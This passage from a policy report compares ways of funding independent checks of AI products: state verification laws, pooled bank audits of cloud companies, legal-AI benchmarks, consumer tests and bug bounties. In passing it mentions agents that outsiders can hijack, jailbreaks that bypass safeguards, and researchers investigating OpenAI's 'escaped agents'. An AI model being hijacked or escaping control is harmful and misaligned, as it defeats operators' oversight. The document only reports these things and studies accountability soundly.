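Kalkar and colleagues list four American states that passed laws on independent AI evaluation in 2026. Virginia's law only orders a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful. The laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois go further, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, none sets up a common fund.

California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations apply to a state agency to be designated as independent verification organisations (IVOs) by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. An organisation that wants to act as an IVO needs the designation by 2028, but no AI company has to hire one. Whoever commissions an evaluation therefore pays for it, presumably the provider in most cases.

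Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, starts a voluntary pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it, so it has its own reason to pay for verification. It also has a reason to prefer a lenient verifier. A customer who later contests the company's safety claim may have to rebut a certificate the company paid for.

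Of the three, only Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July, makes evaluation compulsory. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must have outside auditors review how they handle catastrophic risks every year. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Without a common fund, developers will probably hire the auditors themselves, in which case the independence requirement presumably rules out shareholdings and other business ties but not the audit fee. The developer would then still be the auditor's customer, as in Gujarat under the old rules.

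The Illinois law would not help the 200 deployers, because misreading invoices isn't a catastrophic risk. They could look for a designated evaluator under the other two, but they would still have to raise the $400,000.

### Should providers or customers pay?

One argument for charging providers is that they create the risks, profit from the products and know the most about them. Kalkar and colleagues cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that people engaged in risky activities may invest too little in understanding or reducing the danger. Requiring providers to pay for verification would make it a cost of doing business.

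A levy on providers also deals with free-riding among customers. If the invoice model's provider paid $400,000 for the test and raised its prices to recover it, each of the 200 deployers would pay about $2,000 and none could opt out. Collecting money from one provider is also much easier than collecting it from 200 customers. Competition might stop the provider from passing on the full amount, and its owners would then bear some of the cost.

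Making providers fund the testing risks giving them influence over it. They can lobby for a smaller levy or easier questions. A flat fee would also burden a start-up more than OpenAI, so the levy should rise with a provider's size.

Customers who pay for testing can ask for tests of how they use a product, such as to read handwritten invoices, which a provider might leave out. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current laws and proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and the companies that build the most advanced models, while organisations that use AI need evidence about everyday failures. An evaluator that depends on customers for contracts has more reason to provide that evidence. Charging customers also means that those who have no use for a particular test don't have to pay for it.

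Charging customers for testing is hardest to justify when one published result would help everyone. It is easier to justify when results differ from site to site, as with the sepsis model, or when customers already work together, as banks do when they share audits of cloud suppliers.

Coffee's compromise for credit ratings could be adapted for AI by having the provider pay for the test and letting the people who rely on the result choose the tester. A committee of the 200 deployers would write the questions and hire the evaluator. Because the committee would be spending the provider's money, it might order a $2 million test when a $400,000 one would be enough. Someone else, such as a regulator or a fund administrator, would have to set the budget.

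## Joint audits by customers of the same supplier

In a joint audit, several customers of one supplier inspect it together and share the cost. European banks, which call this a pooled audit, have inspected the big cloud companies this way since 2017. These companies rent out computing power and storage, so a bank that uses one runs part of its business on machines it can't see. Each bank already had a legal duty to check its suppliers, so the banks could start without a levy or a central fund.

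### The right to inspect a supplier

Most customers can't demand to see a supplier's data centres or internal records, but banks in the EU can, because the rules require them to include that right in their contracts. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, explains that a financial firm moving important work to the cloud needs both unrestricted audit rights and the ability to use them.

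In *Agile with compliance*, a talk about Deutsche Börse's move to the cloud, Christian Tuffers recalls that regulators would accept American cloud companies as long as his firm stayed in control. When the firm first proposed a full audit to one of them, the idea was "not compatible with their culture". Tuffers says that auditing a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft would also have been "far too big for us" to do alone.

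In May 2017, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, released guidance that let a bank join other clients of the same cloud company in an audit instead of conducting its own, according to RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits*. Deutsche Börse started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) the following month.

The main law is now the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology risks in finance. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sets out DORA's requirements in its guide to cloud outsourcing (ECB, 2025). If a technology service supports one of a bank's critical or important functions, the contract must let the bank inspect and audit the supplier. Detailed rules under DORA allow joint audits and forbid banks from relying, over time, only on audit reports that the supplier makes available.

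Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, objected when the ECB consulted on the guide, arguing that banks should find its certificates useful because independent auditors issue them and DORA lets the EU's own overseers rely on them. The ECB replied in its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) that certificates could only supplement a bank's own review. In the same document, it told six other organisations that it was good practice to replace audits of the largest cloud companies with regular independent certification, which the cloud company would initiate and supervisors would confirm. That is hard to reconcile with the guide, which calls suppliers' statements and certificates insufficient on their own.

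The guide also recommends that each bank in a joint audit contribute at least one technical expert, and that the banks take turns leading the team to avoid blind spots. They could agree the audit plan by consensus. These recommendations aren't binding, but Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) notes that supervisors will use the guide as a benchmark when assessing banks.

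### From agreement to follow-up

*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) explains that the group and the supplier first agree on the audit's approximate scope and timing, and invite other regulated financial firms to join. To take part, a firm must already be a customer with unrestricted audit rights and must provide at least one auditor and one legal contact. It also signs a general collaboration agreement with the other members.

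The supplier then confirms that each participant has the right to audit it, and waives the confidentiality terms that would otherwise stop its customers from sharing what they learn. Without this waiver, fifty customers could each have an audit right and still be unable to audit the supplier together.

The participants sign a second agreement on the scope of the audit and the staff each will supply. They rank the most serious risks, write a detailed plan and send the supplier a first request for documents. During fieldwork they question the supplier's staff, examine evidence remotely and visit data and operations centres. According to AWS, the participants work from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security measures maintained by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. Tuffers says members divide the areas of control among themselves, so a fairly small firm can take part in a full audit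 of Amazon.

After the audit, the auditors write up their observations, check the facts with the supplier and send it the final report. All participants see all the evidence, but each decides for itself how much a weakness matters to its business. They can pursue the supplier for fixes individually or as a group. At Deutsche Börse, Tuffers's own team did this follow-up, which he said "is not so nice for me".

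In 2018 each participant paid for its own staff and travel, and the group did not jointly hire an outside firm. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, which announces a discussion with Commerzbank staff, mentions a "compensation structure" that reflects the collective effort, so members may also compensate one another.

The group began with a pilot audit of AWS in late 2017 and completed its first full audit, of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, in 2018. It had 39 members by April 2021 (Urbas, 2021, *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*) and more than 50 by the 2022 AWS audit. Tuffers reports yearly audits of all three big American cloud companies. AWS counts its 2023 audit as the fifth and has since completed the 2024 audit and begun the 2025 one.

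An audit can take most of a year. The 2022 audit of AWS ran from February to December, with visits to Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt, and AWS says the 2024 audit ran over the same months. Google's audit for 2020 took about six months, and the auditors did all of it remotely because of the pandemic.

### How much a joint audit saves

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the saving with two customers whose separate audits would each take 100 units of effort. They assume that each audit spends 80 units on questions both customers share and 20 on questions specific to one customer. If the customers audit together, the supplier faces 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 units of auditing instead of 200.

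Under the same assumptions, if *n* customers split the shared part equally, each spends 20 + 80/*n* units and the supplier deals with 80 + 20*n*.

| Customers | Effort per customer | Supplier's effort, joint audit | Supplier's effort, separate audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| 10 | 28 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 21.6 | 1,080 | 5,000 |

A customer gets most of the saving in a group of ten, and adding another 40 members saves it only about six more units. The calculation leaves out the effort of coordinating the group, which grows with membership, so a bank might be better off in a smaller group. The supplier's saving keeps growing as members join, which helps explain why cloud companies accept joint audits and even advertise them.

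The 80:20 split is only an illustration. AWS and Google publish how long their audits lasted but not how many days of work the audits took, so it is hard to say how close the real saving is to these figures.

Banks have more suppliers than they can easily audit. Two Deutsche Bank auditors, Boaretto and Pasini (2025), report in their presentation *An Innovative and Effective Approach on Third Parties Auditing (featuring AI)* that the bank's Italian arm used more than 500 third-party services in 2024, about 400 of them from outside the group. A joint audit of three cloud companies leaves the bank to check nearly all of these services by itself.

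### Hiring one auditor for the whole group

Irish banks told the ECB that auditing alongside competitors would create unacceptable security risks, because it could expose their data and systems to one another. They preferred to have an outside firm audit the supplier for the group.

Several Luxembourg financial institutions have since jointly audited LuxTrust, which provides electronic identities and signatures. ABBL's *DORA* (2026), published by the country's bankers' association, describes the arrangement. One bank took the lead, gathered the others' requirements and organised the tender, and the consultancy Wavestone carried out the audit. The association says this reduced costs but gives neither the amount saved nor the number of participants.

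A London group took longer to get started. The Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT), a City of London trade body and charity, developed its Cloud Pooled Audit Group with the accounting firm Grant Thornton in 2019. WCIT (2025) announced in January that the group had finished its first audit, of a major cloud company it didn't name. More banks have joined for the next round. The announcement mentions a lighter burden on each bank but, again, gives no figure.

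Hiring an outside firm for a joint audit makes it easier for banks to keep their confidential information from each other and saves them from having to find specialist staff, but they learn less about the supplier first-hand. Europe's savings banks also warned the ECB that a group of banks might unknowingly hire the same firm whose review had led to the supplier's certificate. They wanted the whole sector to agree on which firms may audit cloud companies and how thorough the audits should be, so that every bank could rely on the results.

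### Why banks have less reason to free-ride

A bank that stays out of a joint audit doesn't see the report, whereas a company that kept its $2,000 in the example of the 200 deployers could still read the test result. AWS, for instance, gives its audit results only to the participants and their regulators. The bank must still satisfy its own supervisor. In Google's account of the 2020 audit, Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, explained that regulators treat a cloud company's controls as part of the bank's own and expect the bank to audit them. In the 50-member example, a bank that left the group would save 21.6 units of effort but then need 100 for its own audit.

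The report is therefore a club good, and regulation gives banks a reason to join the audit. Secrecy alone probably wouldn't be enough. Without a duty to look for themselves, many banks would accept the supplier's certificates, which cost them little, and skip the audit. Some evidently do so despite the duty, since the ECB wrote in its 2025 guide that most of the institutions it supervises rely solely on suppliers' statements and outside certification. The duty's effect therefore depends on how well supervisors enforce it.

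Members can also free-ride inside the group. Since everyone sees all the evidence, a bank could send one inexperienced auditor and leave the difficult areas to others. Giving each member its own areas should help, because the others can see who hasn't finished.

### What everyone else learns

Other customers learn very little from these audits. AWS publishes the dates, places and general topics, and the passage it quoted from the 2023 report is a thank-you to the company for its help. A business choosing a cloud company can find out that auditors looked at how AWS controls access to data, but not whether they found a problem.

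Only regulated financial firms may join the group, so a hospital or a maker of recruitment software can't pay to get the report. A bank that is still deciding whether to join can see the group's methods but none of its findings about a particular supplier. Customers outside the group still benefit if the cloud company fixes a weakness for everyone.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of weaknesses in systems that banks depend on would help attackers, and a supplier that expected publicity might show the auditors less. But the group could publish how many serious weaknesses it found and how many the supplier had fixed a year later. Other customers would learn a good deal from those figures without attackers gaining much.

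### Where joint audits fall short

Members don't all need to know the same things. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, told the ECB that firms use different services from the same cloud company, and that some matter more to one firm than to another. Firms may also not want competitors to know which services they use. The ECB replied that the team should agree on the scope before the audit starts. But if members decide by consensus, any one of them can keep a topic out of the audit.

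If one bank runs its fraud checks on a service that no other member uses, the joint audit will probably leave that service out unless the bank persuades the others to spend time on it and is willing to tell them why. AWS notes that even for services the audit covers, customers must still have their own auditors assess how the customer has configured them.

The usual remedy is to let each bank follow up alone after a joint audit, as the ECB recommends. Carlson and Hubbard (2025), in *Reducing risks with expanding cloud deployment*, give similar advice to American banks. Those banks' industry groups say pooled audits could help "if properly scoped". Each bank pays for its own follow-up, so a customer with unusual needs saves less from joint audits than the others do.

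The supplier has a good deal of control over the audit. In CCAG's procedure, the timing depends partly on the supplier's capacity and readiness. The European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing, whose members include bank auditors, told the ECB that contracts contain audit rights but the necessary information is "not always forthcoming". It added that no bank's audit department could solve this alone and asked for examples of good practice. The ECB said it couldn't provide any and referred the auditors to the contract terms that DORA requires and to the law's new system of direct EU oversight for the most critical suppliers.

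CCAG's auditors have had the same difficulty. They thanked AWS's security team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information", in a passage that AWS quoted as praise. So even with more than 50 members and a contractual right to audit, the group needed that team to press its colleagues for answers.

Suppliers may also charge for being audited. The ECB's draft guide recommended that contracts break down the cost of an on-site audit and state a maximum. Several banking associations objected, and the Irish banks warned that many suppliers waive these charges and might start billing if contracts had to mention them. The final guide recommends only that the contract explain how the cost is calculated.

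### What would carry over to AI models

Banks are the customers most likely to be able to audit an AI provider together. DORA's audit clause applies to technology services that support critical or important functions, which should include an AI model that a bank uses for such a function. The bank can then ask the provider for the same rights it gets from a cloud company. Most of the 200 deployers would have no duty to obtain audit rights, so they could rely on the provider's documents without checking them.

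Privacy law gives many more companies a narrower right. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must let the customer audit how it does so. An employer whose supplier runs CVs through a model could use this right to check who can see the CVs and how long the supplier keeps them, but not how often the model misreads them.

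AWS, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the existing audits may cover some of the machines that run a bank's model. Those audits concern security, access and reliability. They wouldn't show whether the model is as accurate as its developer claims, and the developer is often a different company from the cloud provider.

Customers would also need bargaining power. According to a source quoted by Computer Weekly, the big cloud companies accepted audit terms because refusing would have severely damaged their business with banks. An AI provider that wants banks as customers faces much the same choice, while one that sells mainly to consumers would lose little by refusing. The customers would have to negotiate both a right for each of them to audit the provider and permission to share what they find.

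A joint audit would be most useful for claims about process, such as OpenAI's claims about the settings it used in its safety tests, because auditors could check them against the provider's records. Unlike the researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, customers with a contractual right to audit could return every year and choose their own questions, but they would probably have to keep the answers confidential.

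Accuracy claims are less suitable for joint audits because results depend heavily on how each customer uses the model. If only 30 of the 100 units of effort went on shared questions, each member of a 50-customer group would still have to put in 70.6 units, a reduction of 29% instead of 78%. The reduction would be larger for customers with similar material, such as the invoice readers. They may not need an inspection, since they could share a test, as law firms have done with a joint benchmark. A group without its own specialists could hire an independent verification organisation, much as the Luxembourg banks hired Wavestone.

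Timing would be a problem too. AI providers often replace a model within a year, so an audit that runs from February to December might describe a model that customers no longer use. How a provider tests its models and decides whether to release them probably changes more slowly, so findings about that would stay useful for longer.

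## Published tests by professional groups and consumer organisations

Universities, law firms and consumer organisations have published tests of AI products that anyone can read, whereas banks that audit a cloud company together keep the report to themselves. Publication lets many more customers learn the result, but none of them has to pay for it, so the tester needs some reason other than customers' payments to run the test. In legal research, academics published tests first and large law firms followed.

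### "Hallucination-free" legal research

AI tools for legal research answer lawyers' questions and cite supporting cases and statutes. General chatbots sometimes make up cases, an error known as hallucination, and courts have punished lawyers who cited them. In 2023 and 2024 the big American vendors presented their own tools as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. With this technique, the software searches a legal database and gives the language model the documents it finds along with the question.

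*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, reports that none of the vendors had published clear evidence for these claims. The researchers compiled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools got wrong. Some came from bar exam preparation, some concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original marks, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

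An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained an error or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

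All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general model tested for comparison, but some of their errors were elementary. In one answer from Westlaw's tool, Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by a different judge.

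LexisNexis's claim holds in that last example if read narrowly, because the link did lead to a real case. Magesh and colleagues call this reading irrational, since a tool that linked to the same famous case after every question would also satisfy it. xAI's sentence about "the Grok account" could be defended with a similarly narrow reading.

### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's research tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement, printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that this product wasn't meant for researching case law, and said it had now given the team access to the right tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its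 Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also criticised how the study used the "nearly zero" quotation, which was about the product the researchers hadn't been able to test.

The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had largely caused the problem. The correction didn't help the company, because Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the tool tested first.

LexisNexis replied that nobody from Stanford had contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also pointed to a new version from late April, just after the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI.

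Thomson Reuters responded to the updated study by reporting about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In its internal tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with Stanford's 42%. That comparison slightly exaggerates the conflict, because a quarter of the Westlaw answers were incomplete rather than false. But even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate, the tool would reach only 67%, and with 202 questions the sampling error is at most about seven points either way.

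The most likely explanation is that the questions differed. Thomson Reuters said the study included types of questions that it rarely or never sees, and Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose hard questions and weren't estimating the error rate in everyday use. Both figures could therefore be right. But only Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, so nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure.

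The study gave law firms enough information to decide whether to verify citations, since a tool that gets one in six hard questions wrong needs checking. It also made some buyers wary of academic testing. Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, told Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse, that he supported independent tests but that this one might have "put a stain" on academics who run them.

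### Law firms supply the questions

Law firms were separately testing the same products. Nikki Shaver, head of the industry analysis firm Legaltech Hub, said in its *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* that it "didn't make sense for firms to be doing that work". Her company joined with Vals AI, a start-up that tests AI models, to run one test for everybody.

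Eight law firms wrote more than 500 sample questions for Vals, with documents, model answers and the points a good answer had to contain. Vals couldn't easily have bought this material. Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips, McDermott Will & Emery and Ogletree Deakins agreed to be named, and the other four stayed anonymous. Most of the material came from firms among the 100 largest in the United States, so here too large customers did work that also benefited small ones, contributing lawyers' time rather than money.

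Vals AI published the results in February 2025. An outside company recruited ordinary lawyers to do the same work without AI and without knowing they were part of a study. A language model graded all the answers, checking each against one required point at a time. Grading by hand would have taken one person over 400 hours, or more than $40,000 at $100 an hour.

The table gives each participant's score in per cent. A dash means that the vendor didn't enter its product for the task.

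| Task | Lawyers | Harvey Assistant | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Oliver | Lexis+ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71 | 75 | 73 | 69 | 64 | withdrew |
| Answering questions about a document | 70 | 95 | 90 | 73 | 74 | withdrew |
| Summarising documents | 50 | 72 | 77 | 59 | 62 | withdrew |
| Amending and comparing contracts | 80 | 65 | – | 54 | – | – |
| Analysing court transcripts | 54 | 78 | – | 65 | – | – |
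| Building a chronology | 80 | 80 | 78 | withdrew | 67 | – |
| Searching US company filings | 70 | withdrew | – | – | 55 | – |

The lawyers' scores are a weak basis for comparison. The lawyers tended to answer briefly and lost marks for leaving out details, which a client might not have minded. The grading may also have inflated everyone's scores, because Vals had people review the answers that the grading model had failed but doesn't mention a similar review of those it had passed. The report gives two different scores for Harvey's work on contracts, 65.0% in its table and 59.4% in its text.

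Vendors make their boldest claims about legal research, which Vals AI covered in a separate report in October 2025. *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialised tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions, with Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss now among the contributing firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Counsel Stack scored 81% for accuracy, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%. The specialised tools averaged 76% for source quality, against ChatGPT's 70%.

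These scores don't measure how often a tool makes up a case or misstates one. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were false. The Stanford study is still the more direct challenge to the claim that a tool is free of hallucinations, while the Vals reports are more useful for choosing between products.

Neither report discloses who paid for it. Both disclose that Vals has "a customer relationship with one or more of the participants", without naming them. Vals also shares investors with Harvey, a company it tested. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, Sequoia Capital took part in Vals's first funding round in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz led a $40 million round in August 2026. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that both firms also invested in Harvey the following month. Nothing suggests that these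 ties influenced Harvey's scores, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in Vals long after the test. But a law firm would want to know about them, just as an investor would want to know who pays for a credit rating.

Vals planned to repeat the study every year. Its legal tests from 2026 appear to cover AI models rather than the products that law firms buy. In November, Vals and NextLadder Ventures, another of its investors, reported on how well 23 models help people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for pointing people to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

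### What a right to withdraw does to the results

Vals let every vendor withdraw from any task, or from the whole study, until publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals had written the February report. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the results out of date and inaccurate (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*). Harvey and vLex, the maker of Vincent AI, each withdrew from one task.

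None of the three largest legal research companies took part in the October report. vLex agreed to participate but later withdrew, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. The test might have settled the argument that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had started with their claims, but neither company opted in, and their spokespeople gave no reason, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted the market leaders' absence in its headline.

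LexisNexis's reason may be true, but any vendor that updates its product often could give the same reason at any time. Vals could have addressed the objection by publishing the old score with its date and a note about the upgrade.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* suggests that companies have a commercial motive for taking part or staying out. A market leader has more to lose from a comparison, even if it trails by only one point, while a small company gains just from appearing in the table. Alexi (2025) publicised its "strong performance" in a press release as soon as the October report appeared, and noted that many well-known companies had chosen not to participate.

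Suppose five tools score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, for an average of 70. If the two weakest withdraw, readers see an average of 75 and conclude that even the worst product gets 70. Vals prints margins of error of up to about seven points, but these cover chance in the choice of questions and don't account for vendors withdrawing. Letting vendors choose their tasks has a similar effect. CoCounsel had the highest average in the February report, 79.5%, but Thomson Reuters had entered it for only four of the seven tasks.

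The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, in theory, buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. If buyers assume that a missing score is a bad one, a vendor whose tool scored 65 would rather publish than be mistaken for one whose tool scored 60, and in the end only the vendor with the worst score has any reason to withhold it. This works only if buyers know which vendors had a result and withheld it. In February, Vals named the vendors that withdrew. In October, it wrote only that vendors who had earlier opted into legal research "chose not to be included". Artificial Lawyer knew of at least one big company that took the test and then kept its results private, but didn't name it.

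The right to withdraw got vendors to take part. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, compared recruiting everyone to a "diplomatic mission". Most of the vendors gave Vals a direct connection to their software, which saved about 100 hours of copying and pasting. A tester could keep most of that benefit by letting vendors withdraw only before they see their scores. Buyers would at least learn if vendors refused those terms.

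A vendor can also run its own test. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's performance on 50 complex tasks from CoCounsel Bench, a set of tests that Thomson Reuters developed. Alexander, a vice president at the company, reasonably argues that the choice of tasks determines what a good score means. Customers therefore still have to rely on the vendor's word when the vendor chooses the tasks.

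### Buying the product like anyone else

Consumer organisations have avoided the withdrawal problem for decades by testing products without asking the manufacturer's permission. Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany buy most of their test products anonymously from ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared samples. Stiftung Warentest shows companies its measurements before publication so that they can point out mistakes, but they can't have their products removed from the results table.

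The three organisations carry no advertising in their magazines and get most of their income from readers. In the early 2020s Consumer Reports took in more than $200 million a year, mostly from members, with the rest from donations and grants. Which? took in roughly £100 million a year, largely from subscriptions, and its commercial arm supports the charity that owns it. Stiftung Warentest sells magazines and online access, but the German government founded it in 1964 and has given it grants and endowment capital, partly to replace the advertising income it forgoes.

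Which? and Stiftung Warentest also charge companies to use good test results in their advertising. This is a milder form of vendor-pays than the one in credit ratings, because the company pays only after the result is out and can't order a test. But a test that every product fails still brings in no licence fees. Consumer Reports doesn't let companies use its ratings in advertisements.

Buying anonymously works well for testing AI products that anyone can sign up for. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio without the speaker's help. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no technical check that the speaker had agreed and only asked the user to tick a box. Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorised cloning harder. A test like this is cheap because one successful clone is enough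 to show that a service's safeguards can fail.

Which? ran a more expensive kind of test in November 2025. It put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its specialists rate the answers. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. One question gave the yearly allowance for a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the error. The scores cover clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they aren't error rates. They also don't refute any particular claim, since the providers already warn that their chatbots make mistakes.

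The clearest change by a company followed a test of pricing rather than safety. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two partner organisations reported on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service that used AI-assisted software to experiment with prices. More than 400 volunteers had looked up the same products in the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. A shopper acting alone could not have discovered this, because each one saw only one price. Instacart ended the price experiments later that month.

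### Readers who never subscribe

Most people who benefit from a consumer test don't pay for it. They read the main finding in a newspaper, ask a friend who subscribes or borrow the magazine from a library. Others buy a product that the manufacturer improved after a bad review.

A consumer organisation can survive this because it needs to collect only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a test costs £60,000 and saves 500,000 people £5 each, or £2.5 million in all. If 1,000 of them take out a £60 subscription because of the test, their payments cover its cost, which is 2.4% of the total saving. Selling many tests together also helps. Subscribers pay for access to hundreds of results, most of them about products they haven't yet thought of buying, so they never have to decide, as the 200 deployers did, whether one particular test is worth the money.

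A paywall turns test results into a club good, but it protects some results better than others. A detailed table ranking 40 washing machines is hard to pass on in conversation, so people pay to see it. The finding that a provider's accuracy claim is false fits into one sentence, and once a newspaper has printed it, people can learn it without a subscription. Paywalls are therefore better at funding comparisons than challenges. They also keep warnings from people who can't afford a subscription, which is a problem for an organisation meant to protect consumers.

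Government funding and endowments don't depend on who reads the result. An endowment is safer for the tester, because a government can cut next year's grant more easily than it can take back capital. But at a return of 3% a year, an endowment would need about $13 million to pay for one $400,000 test annually.

Because consumer organisations rely on readers' money, they also have little reason to test software that few subscribers buy, such as tools that read invoices, rank job applicants or predict sepsis, even though many subscribers are patients and job applicants. They have much more reason to compare popular chatbots. For the specialised products, a trade association would probably better meet deployers' needs, with members' dues paying for all its tests together.

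### When the product changes after the test

An AI product can change overnight under the same name, unlike a washing machine, which stays the same for as long as it is on sale. Magesh and colleagues noticed the tools' answers changing while they were still testing, and couldn't tell whether the vendor had altered its software or the underlying model had changed. Vals collected its legal research answers in the first three weeks of July 2025 and published the results in mid-October. If vendors release a major update every six months, the results were about halfway through their useful life when they were published.

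Automatic tests can keep up better with new models. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking based on public legal reasoning tasks, had compared 149 models by October 2026. The leading models scored around 88%, within a third of a percentage point of each other. The ranking adds new models as they appear, which is possible because the tasks have fixed answers that software can mark. The open-ended questions in the Stanford study required people to read the cited cases, and repeating that work for each update would be expensive.

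Testing a product repeatedly creates a further problem, because the provider receives the questions. It could train a later model on them or fix those errors, and the score would rise without the product getting much better. The risk is greatest when the tasks are public. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* describes a comparison of programs that detect AI-written text, which used 494 private writing samples, half written by people and half rewritten by AI. Such a comparison would be a fair test of a claim like Workado's "98 percent", provided that the samples stay private or the tester replaces them from time to time.

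An old test result still has some value. If a vendor says that an update fixed the problem, customers can ask for new results from the same test. A finding about how a company words its claims also stays relevant longer than an error rate. LexisNexis promised only that the linked cases existed, and no update to Lexis+ AI changes what that promise covers.

### Claims that a purchaser can't test

Some products aren't for sale to the people who would test them. Westlaw's research tool was available to law firms but not to universities when Magesh and colleagues at Stanford first asked for access, and they found access to newer products such as Harvey even more restricted. A consumer organisation can't anonymously buy software that a vendor sells only under contract to large firms, and such a contract may forbid the customer to publish tests. A law firm that already has the product could run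 the tests, but if its contract forbids publishing them, it would need the vendor's permission or have to risk breaching the contract.

A purchaser also can't reproduce a figure that depends on what other customers do. Thomson Reuters could settle much of the argument about its 90% figure by giving an independent tester a random sample of real questions, with clients' details removed. Without such a sample, outsiders can only show how the tool performs on questions they choose.

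Consumer organisations cannot practically test for very rare failures because they would need too many conversations. If a provider claims that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. The provider may get that many from its users in a morning, but a consumer organisation would have to generate them and have somebody judge the answers.

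A promise to delete conversations after 30 days is also beyond a purchaser's reach, as are claims about process.

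## Bug bounties and permission to test

A bug bounty is a reward, usually paid by the provider, for reporting a flaw under set rules. The finder earns money for a report that protects every customer once the provider fixes the flaw, so customers don't have to organise, pay or even know about the flaw. Software companies have long paid bounties for reports of security flaws, and AI providers now pay for reports of some kinds of model misbehaviour.

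The provider pays for a bug bounty, as a bond issuer pays for its rating, but bounty hunters have no reason to be lenient because they earn money only if they report something. The provider's influence comes from writing the bounty program's rules.

### How a programme works

OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers AI agents that an outsider can hijack or that do something harmful, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Reports of the last two mainly protect OpenAI. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, but OpenAI runs private programmes for some of these.

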